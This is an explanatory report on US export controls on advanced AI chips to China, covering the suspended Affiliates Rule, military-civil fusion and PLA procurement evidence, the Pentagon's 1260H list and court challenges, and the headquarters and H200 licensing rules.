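BIS called a listed firm's significant minority stake in a foreign company a red flag, meaning a warning sign that the seller must investigate before going ahead. It also counted other close ties, such as shared directors, as red flags. A seller did not automatically need a licence to sell a server to a foreign company that was 33 percent owned by a listed firm, but it had to satisfy itself that the server would not end up with that owner.

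BIS was stricter when the ownership percentage was unknown. A seller who knew that a customer had a listed owner had to find out how much that owner held. If the seller could not find out, it needed a licence or an exception before shipping. This part of the Affiliates Rule worked like default-deny licensing because missing information stopped the sale, whereas for most buyers it did not.

In November 2026, BIS instead restricted Aivres's main route by country, through the new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours. The exclusion for American buyers that Morrison Foerster describes does not help a Malaysian cloud company whose supplier is in California.

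### How many companies the rule covered

WireScreen estimated that the rule extended controls to more than 20,000 companies, and that about a third of listed companies had at least one subsidiary covered by it. If that share holds across the whole Entity List, roughly 1,000 listed firms would have an average of 20 covered subsidiaries each, so large industrial groups probably account for much of the total.

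WireScreen sells ownership data to companies that screen their customers, so it benefits commercially from a high number. The count also depends on how well registers record ownership, particularly through several layers of holding companies. It is still a useful rough guide to scale, but a poor measure of trade. Many of the 20,000 may never have bought anything subject to the EAR, while a single server company could account for billions of dollars.

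### Rare earths and the suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On 9 October 2025, ten days after it took effect, China's commerce ministry announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply.

Parts of the Chinese measures closely resembled American ones. Some goods made outside China would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry also said that it would in principle refuse licences for buyers on its own control lists and for subsidiaries in which those buyers held 50 percent or more. Three days later it complained that Washington had expanded its controls in a way that affected thousands of Chinese companies. Controls this detailed must have taken longer than ten days to draft, so the Affiliates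 Rule probably influenced the timing of the announcement more than the content of the controls.

President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to pause their new measures for a year. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October controls. PC Gamer notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were not part of the discussions. The United States kept its restrictions on the chips themselves.

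When the one-year suspension ran out, BIS extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented this as more time for the trade truce. Later in November, China extended some of its own suspensions into January. According to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026), these cover restrictions on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and stricter checks on the users of some graphite shipments. These controls are separate from China's October 2025 rare-earth rules.

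The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has suspended but has not repealed the Affiliates Rule. The rule will return in January on its original terms unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the text. In the extension notice, BIS said it had not yet considered the public's comments on the rule and would do so in future rulemaking.

The rule was convenient to bargain with because Washington could suspend it for thousands of companies at once, without saying that any of them was harmless, and reinstate it just as quickly. But without the rule, BIS had to go back to naming subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Speedmatrix.

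### What an ownership test catches

Wholly owned subsidiaries are the easiest to cover. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, it would have covered Speedmatrix as soon as BIS listed Megaspeed, along with any new company that Megaspeed set up afterwards. A similar rule in 2023 could have covered Inspur's subsidiaries up to two years before BIS named them, provided Inspur held at least half the shares. It would also have covered new subsidiaries, without a committee vote, during the year in which BIS stopped adding to the Entity List.

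A seller can apply the test only if it can find the owners. If a listed Chinese institute owns the two holding companies behind the Johor start-up, the start-up is covered, but a seller that cannot find out who owns the holding companies may never know. BIS tried to address this by warning that it would apply strict liability, meaning a seller can face civil penalties for shipping to a covered company even if it did not know who the owners were. Sellers therefore have a reason to investigate, but the warning does not give them access to ownership records.

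A listed parent can also get below the 50 percent threshold by selling shares. If it cuts its stake from 100 percent to 49 percent, it can remain the largest shareholder as long as the other 51 percent is split among several buyers, who may be friendly investors or state funds. Inspur's reported stake in Aivres fell from 100 percent to about a third, although no public evidence shows that it sold shares because of export controls. Sugon's 30 percent stake in Suma would have been too small to fall under the rule even before Sugon sold it.

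Nominees, who hold shares on behalf of somebody else, are harder to detect. Megaspeed's registered owner is a shell company belonging to its Singaporean director, James Tan. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office, a human resources manager said that Tan was never there and that most of the other directors were based in China. Nvidia's compliance team had concluded that Megaspeed belonged entirely to a company outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Both accounts can be true, because someone can legally hold shares while other people make the decisions. A test based on registered ownership cannot detect this.

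Successor firms may have no ownership link to the firms they succeed. Nettrix is one possible example, and the Times found another, Maginfra, while investigating Inspur. Maginfra, a Chinese company, imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, including over 1,500 at prices consistent with high-end AI equipment, according to *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). It has no obvious corporate connection to Inspur, but it has state backing, its address is close to Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. Chinese universities, some of them involved in defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur built together. Maginfra did not reply to the Times.

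Under the Affiliates Rule, evidence like this could have been a red flag if a seller had come across it, but it would not have triggered a licence requirement based on ownership. A newspaper investigated across several countries to piece it together, which is more than most sellers will do before filling an order.

The rule also applies only when a firm has a listed owner. CBS News's *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two California companies buying Nvidia's advanced chips, Aivres and RiCloud AI, have Chinese owners. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its incorporation. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen, and Yuxing's chief executive holds a degree from a Chinese military college, according to *US-based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). RiCloud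 agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. Even if RiCloud were outside the United States, the rule would not cover it without a listed company in its ownership chain. Licensing based on the ultimate parent's headquarters deals with this problem for exports, but not for sales within California, which are not exports.

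The gap is wider still for factories that work closely with a listed firm. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the network of chip plants around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It concluded that the entity-list approach was easy to circumvent but fixable. One option it discussed was to extend US jurisdiction to equipment with any American content. That would put more goods under US control, but BIS would still have to identify the plants or restrict sales to all of them.

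BIS could use a test of control instead of ownership. European Union and British financial sanctions also cover companies that a sanctioned person controls without a majority stake. Such a test could cover a company in which a listed firm holds only 49 percent of the shares and appoints the whole board. But control is a matter of judgement, so two careful sellers could disagree about the same company. A fixed percentage is easier to apply, which also makes it easier to avoid.

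### Exporters' objections

Exporters' main complaint is that searching for a customer's name was no longer enough. They also had to know the customer's shareholders, and often the shareholders' shareholders, at the time of each sale. Some Chinese business databases have restricted foreign users' access in recent years, which makes ownership harder to check. Exporters argue that BIS knows more about ownership than a small distributor does, so it should do the research and publish the results.

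Banks and many large companies already make the same calculation for Treasury sanctions, and specialist firms sell the data. A published list would also go out of date as soon as a company transferred its shares, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve. Still, BIS could have published the subsidiaries it knew about and left exporters responsible for the rest.

Strict liability makes the complaint more serious. A seller can pay for a search, find no listed owner, ship the goods and still be liable if the register was wrong. Regulators usually consider a company's precautions when they set penalties, but a cautious compliance department may still refuse any customer whose ownership is unclear, including some ordinary private companies.

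The rule could also cover established businesses that no one had accused of wrongdoing. Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS listed in December 2024, owns all of Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. The Affiliates Rule therefore covered Nexperia, though a temporary licence allowed some sales to affiliates in allied countries to continue until 28 November 2025. On 30 September, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, citing management failures. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers began running short of parts. The US rule was only one cause of the dispute, but US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption.

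BIS let affiliates request an exclusion. This could help a company with the lawyers and time to apply, but its suppliers might have stopped selling to it while it waited for an answer.

The burden of tracing ownership depends on the product. Indosat paid about $3 million for each of its 32 racks, and a few thousand dollars spent researching a buyer's owners would add very little to that price. But the Affiliates Rule applied the owners' restrictions in full, and those usually cover everything subject to the EAR, so a distributor selling $200 worth of sensors to a Chinese factory had to trace the factory's ownership just as carefully.

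## Military-civil fusion and the problem of identifying military users

An ownership test identifies a military buyer only by its shareholders. A private drone company in Sichuan with no listed owner would pass the test even if the air force were its largest customer. For years, China's leaders have encouraged private companies to sell to the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion. In a statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, the Pentagon says the policy gives the Chinese military access to technology from companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities".

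### What military-civil fusion is

Military-civil fusion grew out of a policy from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the civilian economy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report that Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. In contrast to Deng's policy, Beijing under Xi wants the armed forces to draw on civilian technology and civilian firms to compete with state arms makers for defence contracts.

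The State Council's 2017 plan for AI applied military-civil fusion to the field. It called for regular coordination between universities, companies and the military, and for technology to move both ways between the civilian and military sectors. Chinese officials have used the phrase less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, but they think the goals are the same.

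Much of the policy works through ordinary purchasing. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its tenders and contract awards, and private firms can bid. Small companies have good reasons to do so, since registered military suppliers can get subsidies, margins are often better than in the civilian market, and one public contract can lead to invitation-only ones.

Universities are another channel. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have deep ties to the arms industry and answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also regulates civilian industry. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the seven, hosts a national research centre for unmanned aircraft. Other universities also work with the arms industry. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, has research agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups.

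The state also invests in companies outside the state sector. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested large sums in it. Tengden later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of such a company supplying a complete military system.

The reach of military-civil fusion is disputed. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials tended to describe the strategy as further along than it was. McFaul and colleagues say Beijing's efforts to bring competition into the arms industry have had mixed success. Newcomers still face high barriers, especially for major weapons, where the state groups remain protected. Tengden is an exception, though its founder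 came from the state aircraft industry.

### The legal test for a military buyer

US rules define a military buyer without mentioning fusion. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, section 744.21 of the EAR, first defines a military end use as building an item into a weapon or other product on the US military control lists. The definition also covers anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, upkeep, development or production of such products.

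A military end user is any of the following:

- the national armed services, national guard or national police
- a government intelligence or reconnaissance organisation, apart from the military-intelligence bodies that section 744.22 covers
- anyone else, including a company, whose "actions or functions" are meant to help with a military end use

Only the last item can cover a private company. Suppose a firm in Chengdu makes mapping drones and sells 95 percent of them to farmers, surveyors and power companies, but it also wrote a flight simulator for an army combat drone. The simulator supports the operation of a weapon, so that project looks like a military end use. It is unclear whether the project makes the whole company a military end user, because the definition sets no minimum share of sales. The definition could be read to cover any company with a single military contract, or to exclude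 this one because its "functions" are civilian apart from one military job.

Whether the Chengdu firm is a military end user determines which sales to it need a licence. If it is, the seller needs a licence for any item the rule covers, including parts for the mapping drones. If it isn't, the seller needs one only for items the seller knows will go into the simulator work. The firm could honestly describe itself as a civilian business in either case.

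The military end-user rule covers only goods on a supplementary list for China, but everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for Russia and Belarus. It also depends on what the seller knows, which under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that the goods are for a military use or user. BIS names some military buyers in its Military End-User List but leaves sellers to identify the rest.

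Officials also have to identify military users when they review licence applications. Under section 744.21, they presume denial for any item that needs a licence for some other reason and is going to a Chinese military end user. Identifying these users became more important for AI chips in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing sales of chips like the H200 to China case by case. Before then, it presumed denial for every buyer in China, so it had little need to decide which ones were military.

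### Ninety-seven chips

The best evidence about who supplies the Chinese military comes from its purchasing records. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 66,000 records that military units and state arms companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies (Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi) designed nearly all of the chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them.

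The researchers identified seven suppliers, none of which was on a US list of restricted buyers. They concluded that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed a licence under the rules at the time. They also searched for orders of high-end Chinese AI chips and, CSET reports, found none.

Ninety-seven chips is a very small number. One of the Blackwell racks that Aivres sold to Indosat holds about 72, each far more powerful than any chip on sale in 2020. The study cannot establish how many chips the Chinese military had, because classified purchases do not appear in public records and the military often buys finished AI systems that already contain the chips. But it does show that a military unit could order American chips through a middleman without anyone in the chain needing permission from BIS.

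### Who wins the military's AI contracts

The larger 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues addresses a different question. It covers 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The team found them with keyword searches and a language model, and a person resolved disagreements between the two. The "AI-related" category is broad and includes drones, virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing.

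3,789 organisations bid for this work, and 1,560 won at least one contract. Closer analysis covered the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts as their parents'.

| Type of supplier | Number | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
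| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Eleven of the 15 biggest contract winners were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state electronics group CETC won 90. State companies received about 63 percent of the disclosed contract value in the table. But companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

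The vast majority of these companies and research institutions were not subject to US sanctions, according to the paper, though its summary gives no exact figure. One of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, the most of any company in its group. It had a close connection to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, and the ultimate owners after the sale were iFlytek executives. The Affiliates Rule would not have covered iFlytek Digital on the basis of that ownership, because the executives are not listed.

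The universities are no easier to sort. Fifty-one won at least two contracts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese defence universities rated 29 of them as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not include the other eight. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate, although the tracker rated it low risk.

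These figures have limits. The notices with disclosed values total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. Companies are classed as having "no state ownership" if they did not report any, and the authors expect that many of them have informal or hidden ties to the state. A contract for drone software also doesn't show which chips the supplier uses. The authors say it is unclear whether fusion policy explains the number of private suppliers. China's technology industry grew enormously over the same period, and some of these firms might have sought military customers without the policy.

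### Requests for restricted chips

Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, looked more directly at chips, analysing more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records and tracing a network of 374 organisations, including military units, universities, shell companies and commercial middlemen. The records show that purchases of Nvidia's A100, H100, A800 and H800 continued after the United States restricted them. About 500 of the records involved military units trying to get such chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. WireScreen concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages without stopping the purchases.

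Some of the sellers were Nvidia partners. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* compared Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with WireScreen's records. It found partners that had won contracts from five of the Seven Sons, from subsidiaries of three large arms groups, and from one PLA unit. The average contract with a listed or military-linked buyer was worth about $250,000. In some tenders, the buyers asked for Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every deal included them.

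McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes individual requests for Nvidia chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to support research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, using language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two months later another tender sought a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. A request does not prove delivery, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate how many American chips the military uses. Many tenders require domestic technology instead. The requests for Nvidia chips show that at least some units were willing to rely on American hardware, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the PLA "simply can't rely" on it, for security reasons.

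### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act requires the US Defense Department to publish its own yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company can qualify through ties to the military or to certain state bodies, or as a "military-civil fusion contributor". In December 2024 Congress widened the ties that count to include affiliation, which it defined as a close formal or informal association.

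The list is not an export control, so an American company can still sell a listed firm anything that needs no licence. The department has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Listing also harms a company's reputation.

The latest version of the 1260H list came out in June 2026. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that it removed 10 names and added 65, of which 17 were parent companies and 48 were subsidiaries of companies already listed. The total rose from 134 in 2025 to 188. The Pentagon had posted an almost identical list in February and withdrawn it about an hour later. The only notable difference the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found was that the June version kept the memory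 chipmakers YMTC and CXMT.

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives short reasons for its listings. It lists Alibaba as indirectly affiliated with the agency that supervises state-owned companies, and as a contributor to military-civil fusion because of its affiliation with MIIT. It gives the same reasons for Baidu. MIIT regulates telecoms and internet services throughout China, so every large Chinese internet company has to deal with it. The notice does not explain what makes Alibaba's and Baidu's dealings with MIIT close enough to count as affiliation. Several smaller firms are on the list partly because the Chinese government named them "Little Giants", a label it has given to thousands of specialised companies.

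Alibaba and Baidu both strongly reject the description, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, in a statement carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *五角大楼将药明康德从1260H项下“中国军工企业”名单中移除* (2026). In the statement, the ministry objects to the lists but does not deny that fusion exists. China could hardly deny it, having promoted the policy in its own plans.

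One company has shown in court how weak the evidence behind an entry can be. WuXi AppTec carries out research and manufacturing for drug companies and earns about 70 percent of its revenue from American customers. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026 with a one-sentence explanation. WuXi saw the internal report behind that sentence only after it sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the report gave three grounds:

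- The state aircraft group AVIC held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund.
- WuXi had allegedly conducted five studies, or sets of studies, with universities under the state defence-industry agency.
- A WuXi subsidiary had carried out one study with the PLA's general hospital.

The judge found that the department had mixed up the fund's stake in WuXi with WuXi's share of the fund's portfolio, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). The two can be very different. A $100 million fund that puts 5.32 percent of its money into a company worth $50 billion owns about 0.01 percent of that company.

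On 7 August the court barred the department from enforcing the listing while the case continued. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the court considered all three grounds factually deficient. This was a notable defeat because courts defer heavily to the government on national security. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November but reserved the right to list it again (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*).

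The drone maker DJI has had less success so far. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a fresh review of its listing, because the lower court had relied only on the unclassified record when it found that DJI contributed to China's defence industry (Chu 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing*). A judge will now examine the classified evidence, and DJI stays on the list in the meantime (Tom's Hardware, *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*). That evidence could help the government.

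### From fusion to a whole country

If naming military buyers is this difficult, a government might stop trying and restrict the country instead. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI chips would help the Chinese military.
2. Sellers and officials cannot reliably tell which Chinese buyers serve it.
3. The military can gain the use of chips that civilian buyers in China own.
4. So a government that wants to keep the chips from the Chinese military has to restrict sales to China as a whole.

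The conclusion also depends on the premise that the harm from the chips that would reach the military outweighs the loss from refusing everyone else. Someone could accept every numbered step and still oppose the policy because they think the military would gain little or American chipmakers would lose too much.

The CSET studies give good support to the claim that military users are hard to identify, but not for every kind of buyer. CETC and the Seven Sons are easy to recognise and list by name, but they can buy through small, little-known firms, as the seven suppliers in the 2022 study illustrate. WuXi's case shows the opposite error, since the Pentagon got basic facts about the company wrong even after exchanging information with it for almost two years.

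If fusion is patchy and many private firms want nothing to do with the army, that helps only if outsiders can tell which firms those are. If they can't, a country-wide rule refuses more harmless buyers, but a list of names works no better. A reluctant owner may also have little say in an emergency. China's 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered mobilisation, and a data centre would be an obvious candidate.

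Still, "can gain the use of" describes a possibility, and the evidence that this happens involves small numbers of chips. A country-wide rule doesn't prevent small purchases either. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s published its request more than two years after the United States restricted exports of such chips to all of China. Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers. A ban is more likely to stop someone from assembling tens of thousands of chips in one place, and the public records do not show the PLA trying to do that.

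McFaul and Bresnick offer a better reason to worry about large civilian purchases. Chinese military units are asking for commercial language models, including DeepSeek's, for tasks such as translation, cyber operations and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. The military can therefore benefit from chips that never leave a civilian data centre, even if the company using them has no military intentions. If that is the concern, refusing to sell to military buyers wouldn't be enough, even if officials could identify them.

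This version of the argument is more persuasive, but it also applies to more than chip sales. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and so do some American companies, so a Chinese military unit can use American models regardless of chip sales. It is also unknown how much chip controls would hinder the military. Slower chips might delay a Chinese model by months, but nobody has shown how much that delay would matter to a unit that wants to translate documents.

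A more general objection is that the argument would rule out nearly all trade with China. Armies use laptops, lorries and antibiotics, sellers can't trace where all of those end up, and a state can requisition any of them. If possible military use were enough reason to block a sale, the United States would also have to stop selling such goods to other countries whenever their buyers might resell them to China. China could make the same argument about the United States, whose military buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese officials have long said that many countries combine civilian and military technology.

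The strength of the argument from military-civil fusion depends on the product, because the trade lost has to be weighed against what refusing to sell would achieve. China can make its own lorries, so refusing to sell them would lose a great deal of trade and achieve almost nothing. Advanced AI chips are different because a few companies design nearly all of them, China struggles to make equivalents, and a modest number can do a lot of computation. The argument is therefore strong for the most powerful chips and gets weaker as the threshold for controls falls towards chips that China can already produce.

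CSET's researchers reached a similar view in 2022, before the United States restricted AI chip exports to all of China. They thought controls on particular users were unlikely to be enough, and proposed restrictions based on the technical features of high-end chips, with the support of allies. They opposed a general chip embargo, which they expected to alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick later said of broad restrictions that "there's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

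## Denial by country and by headquarters

In October 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers in China for the fastest AI chips, and required a licence to export any chip above a set level of performance there. A year later it extended this default-deny rule to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the requirement now depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent was based as well as where the chip was going.

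### The destination rule

Under the destination rule, a seller can usually tell from the delivery address whether a sale needs a licence, without knowing much about the customer. Selling an H200 to Tesla's Shanghai business requires one, even though the parent company is in Texas.

Because the buyer's identity matters so little, the easiest way around the rule is to change the chip. In 2022 BIS controlled only chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, which it could sell in China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS brought those chips under control by dropping the limit on links and testing total processing performance and performance density instead. It kept the China-wide licence requirement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg,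 and extended it to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The rule also had a geographical gap. A Shanghai company could have its Singapore subsidiary order H100s for a data centre in Singapore. The seller needed no licence as long as the chips stayed there, because nothing had gone to China.

### The headquarters rule

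BIS filled that gap on 17 November 2023, when it began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips, or computers containing them, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The requirement applied wherever the company operated.

The rule identifies subsidiaries by where their parent company is headquartered, so BIS doesn't need to list them. If a Shenzhen company registers a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, that subsidiary needs a licence immediately, even if no committee knows it exists. The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies that nobody has accused of anything.

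The table shows when the sale of an H100 needs a licence because of the destination or the headquarters alone.

| Buyer | From October 2022 | From November 2023 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company, for use in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German company, for use in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company, for use in Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
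| Malaysian-owned company in Johor | No | No | Yes |
| American company's data centre in Johor | No | No | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
| French-owned company in France | No | No | No |

The seller still has to find the company at the top of the ownership chain and establish where it is run from. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to investigate the ultimate beneficial ownership of all their customers, wherever those customers operate. Checking the place of registration is not enough, because a company can be run from another country. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

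This is simpler than the calculation under the suspended Affiliates Rule, because the seller doesn't have to add up the stakes of listed owners. But a holding company with secret shareholders gets around both tests. Megaspeed had no Chinese parent on paper. A Chinese investor with a 30 percent stake would not normally count as a parent. A firm could also move its real headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, and the seller would then have to judge whether the move was genuine.

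The rule also does not cover sales inside the United States. But if one of the Chinese-owned companies in California that CBS News identified shipped its chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, it would need a licence because its parent is Chinese.

The rule's breadth is a drawback for firms like Volvo Cars, which is based in Gothenburg but majority-owned by Geely, in Hangzhou. As worded, the rule would require Volvo to get a licence to buy a single H100 server for use in Sweden, and BIS would presume denial. If the controls applied only to named firms, Volvo would not be restricted unless there was evidence against it.

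### A year of doubt

For about a year, redrafting left many sellers unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS originally put the rule in section 744.23 of its regulations, among the controls on users and uses. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement, moved the part covering 3A090.a chips into section 742.6 and made it part of the new requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

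A seller could read this in two ways. The headquarters rule was now part of the worldwide requirement, so BIS might not have been enforcing either. Or BIS might have stopped enforcing only what was new in January 2025, in which case the older headquarters rule still applied.

Under the lenient reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a licence for a mid-range 3A090.b chip but not for an H100, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement only for the stronger chips. BIS is unlikely to have intended that. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*, BIS had also warned, along with the May 2025 announcement, that it might list foreign firms that trained certain military-related AI models for companies headquartered in China, even if those firms broke no export rule. Still, a company facing penalties shouldn't have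 to infer the law from what the regulator probably meant.

In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) adopted the strict reading. It said the requirement dated from November 2023 and still applied. On 17 June it added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing 3A090.a chips.

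Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the guidance came just after a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that BIS had never completed the notifications to Congress and to the head of the office that its non-enforcement policy required. That defect did not affect the headquarters rule, which predated the policy.

BIS was more lenient about chips that had already arrived. Normally, anyone who knows that an item was exported illegally may not use, store or service it. The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep doing all three until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that this covers data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Baker McKenzie say that BIS did not define "bona fide", and advise operators to reassess their obligations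 whenever they take on a customer, add capacity or change their services. The sellers got no comparable relief, and Crowell & Moring suggest that companies with possible past violations consider disclosing them voluntarily.

It is hard to estimate how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia, which averaged about $240 million a month, give a sense of scale. At that rate, they would have totaled about $2.3 billion between the May 2025 announcement and the end of February 2026. This figure is not an estimate of the subsidiaries' purchases, because it covers only one exporter and includes goods other than restricted chips and sales to companies without a Chinese parent.

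The best-documented purchases went through companies that were not formally Chinese, such as Megaspeed and Aolani, the cloud company that was buying chips for ByteDance to use. Chinese firms would have had less need for such arrangements if they had been confident that their own subsidiaries could buy freely, so these purchases are weak evidence that many of them, or their suppliers, thought the headquarters rule still applied. The purchases also suggest that the rule had a larger gap than the one in its drafting, since it did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips from someone else. In November 2026, BIS added a separate control on data centres used this way.

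### Case-by-case review for the H200

The Trump administration relaxed the policy for China itself while sellers were unsure how to treat Chinese subsidiaries abroad. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS set out the conditions for case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January.

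The volume limit compares the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips sent to China and Macau with that of the same model sold to American customers for use in the United States:

chips shipped to China and Macau × TPP ≤ 50% × chips shipped to US customers × TPP

Both sides of the comparison refer to the same model, so the TPP cancels out and the limit is half the number of chips delivered to American customers. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s to those customers, it can send 500,000 to China. The count runs from the model's first sale in the United States to the date of the application, so the allowance grows with American sales. A chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero.

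The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

Before export, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the deal. It measures speed, memory and connections on a sample it chooses from each batch. This should stop an exporter from shipping a faster chip under the H200's name, but testing cannot establish who will use the chip. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan qualifies only if it is shipped to the United States first. BIS still presumes denial for direct shipments from Taiwan to China.

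The conditions on customers are broader but harder to verify. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military user or use, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. The customer must describe how it will screen remote users of its chips. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud users located in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. BIS will therefore know which Chinese companies plan to rent the chips, provided the customer discloses them.

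Cloud providers must also promise that, unless BIS agrees, nobody will pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this would prevent a Chinese lab that trains a model on rented H200s from publishing it for anyone to download. The condition seems hard for BIS to enforce once the chips are in a Chinese data centre.

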